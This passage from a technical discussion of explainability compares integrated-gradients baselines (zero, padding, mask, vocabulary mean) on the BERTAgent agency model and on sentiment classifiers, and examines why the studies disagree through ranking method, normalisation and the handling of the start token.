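*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* reached the opposite result. It tested four baselines on BERTAgent, a model that rates agency, using 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from IMDB reviews, 1,335 sentences from women's accounts of verbal abuse, and 300 very short tweets. The work also appears as a longer master's thesis from the University of Padua under the same title.

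The study used 300 steps and deleted between 10% and 85% of the tokens. The four baselines gave similar curves, but the mask had the lowest comprehensiveness in every dataset and the highest sufficiency when few tokens were kept. The paper describes the difference as statistically significant. Zero, padding and the vocabulary mean were about equally good.

Two further criteria produced different orders.

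| Criterion | Best baseline | Worst baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Removal tests | Zero, padding and mean, about equal | Mask |
| Baseline output close to zero | Zero, at most text lengths | Mean, on long texts |
| Approximation error | Mask | Mean |

The mask baseline had the most accurate integral but the least accurate ranking, while the mean baseline had one of the better rankings despite having the least accurate integral. The study also found that the removal scores hardly changed beyond 50 steps, while the approximation error kept falling until about 300, so the order of the tokens evidently settles in far fewer steps than the sum of their attributions.

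The mean baseline's large error may partly reflect how the study defined error. The study takes the gap between the sum of the attributions and $F(x) - F(x')$, then divides it by $|F(x) - F(x')|$. If a text has an output of 0.30 and the baseline's output is 0, a gap of 0.01 is an error of about 3%. If the baseline's output is 0.25, the same gap is an error of 20%. A baseline whose output is close to those of ordinary texts will therefore look less accurate even when the integral is approximated equally well.

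The study used zero as its baseline because it did well on all three criteria. Three psychologists then judged how well the highlighted words matched the expression of agency in 178 texts, but they rated only the results from the zero baseline, so we can't use their judgements to compare baselines.

### Why the studies may disagree

The difference can't be due to the type of model alone. BERTAgent is a RoBERTa model and most work on the mask uses BERT, but Enguehard also tested RoBERTa and found that the mask raised comprehensiveness on all three datasets.

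Whether the tests delete or replace tokens doesn't explain the difference either. The code printed in the thesis for its removal tests deletes tokens from the input. Enguehard's comprehensiveness scores also seem to come from deletion, since gradient times input got nearly the same scores in both sets of results.

A more promising difference is how the studies rank tokens. The usual tests pick the tokens with the highest signed scores, which contribute most toward the predicted class. The BERTAgent study picks the largest scores regardless of sign, because an agency rating can move in either direction, and it measures the absolute change in output. Deleting one token that raises the rating by 0.3 and another that lowers it by 0.3 may leave the rating unchanged, in which case comprehensiveness is zero even though both tokens matter. This could make all four baselines look alike.

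Ignoring the sign can also make the ranking depend on the baseline when it otherwise would not. For example, the toy film classifier adds up one value per word, and the words in "superb decent film" have values of 3, 1 and 0. If every position in the baseline has the value $b$, the scores are $3-b$, $1-b$ and $0-b$, and their signed order is the same for every $b$. But with $b = 2$, the scores are 1, −1 and −2, so "film" has the largest absolute score even though deleting it would not change the classifier's output.

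If this reasoning were right, the baselines with outputs furthest from zero would be harmed most, but the mean had the highest output on long texts and still did well. Absolute ranking may have reduced the differences between the baselines, but it probably isn't why the mask came last.

The studies also scaled different vectors, which may explain the results for zero. In the thesis's code, the path for BERTAgent scales only the word embeddings, and the model adds the position vectors afterwards, so there is no reason for the output to be flat along the path from zero. In the planted-word experiment on BERT, the output does seem to have been flat, and zero was no better than gradient times input. A flat output may therefore have put zero at a disadvantage in one study but not the other. The disagreement about padding and masks remains, and normalisation has no obvious bearing on it.

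The models' tasks and training remain as possible explanations. Enguehard's classifiers predict one of two sentiments, and their output for the mask may happen to be split almost evenly between the two. BERTAgent rates texts on a continuous scale. Its output for a row of masks was steady across text lengths but consistently further from zero than its output for the zero baseline. Fine-tuning may have changed the models' responses to masks in different ways.

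The sufficiency results for BERTAgent deserve less weight than the comprehensiveness results for a separate reason. All four baselines keep the start marker, so its attribution is zero. The printed code for sufficiency keeps only the tokens with the largest scores, so it appears to drop the start marker in most cases. RoBERTa computes its rating from the first position and would then have to use the first remaining word. The comprehensiveness test normally leaves the marker in place because it deletes the tokens with the largest scores.

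Ranking BERTAgent's existing attributions by signed value, or Enguehard's by absolute value, would test some of these explanations without computing new gradients. If the mask baseline still came last for BERTAgent under signed ranking, the task and training would be the most likely cause.

### Similar scores and different words

Zero, padding and the mean may highlight different words even though they have equal removal scores for BERTAgent. The removal test compares the model's outputs after deletion, averaged over many texts, and different deletions can lead to the same output. In "a superb, excellent film", a baseline that ranks "superb" first and one that ranks "excellent" first may get identical scores, even though they give a reader different explanations of the model's positive prediction.

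Counting the top tokens shared by two baselines gives a direct measure of how much the choice matters. If each baseline selects $k$ of the $n$ tokens in a text, two unrelated rankings share $k^2/n$ tokens on average. For the top four tokens in a 20-token sentence, the average is 0.8, so sharing one of the four is about what chance would produce.

Overlap matters most for the decoders behind current chatbots, because all the experiments described here used an LSTM or a relative of BERT. Their main finding, that masks usually beat padding on sentiment classifiers, doesn't apply to a decoder that has neither token. The effects may also differ in size, because a decoder carries the unnormalised embedding past its normalisation layers and chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of two labels. The size of the effect already differed greatly between BERT and the LSTM. With the same planted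 words and datasets, the choice of baseline changed the top word in, at worst, 71% or more of texts on one network and about 2% on the other.
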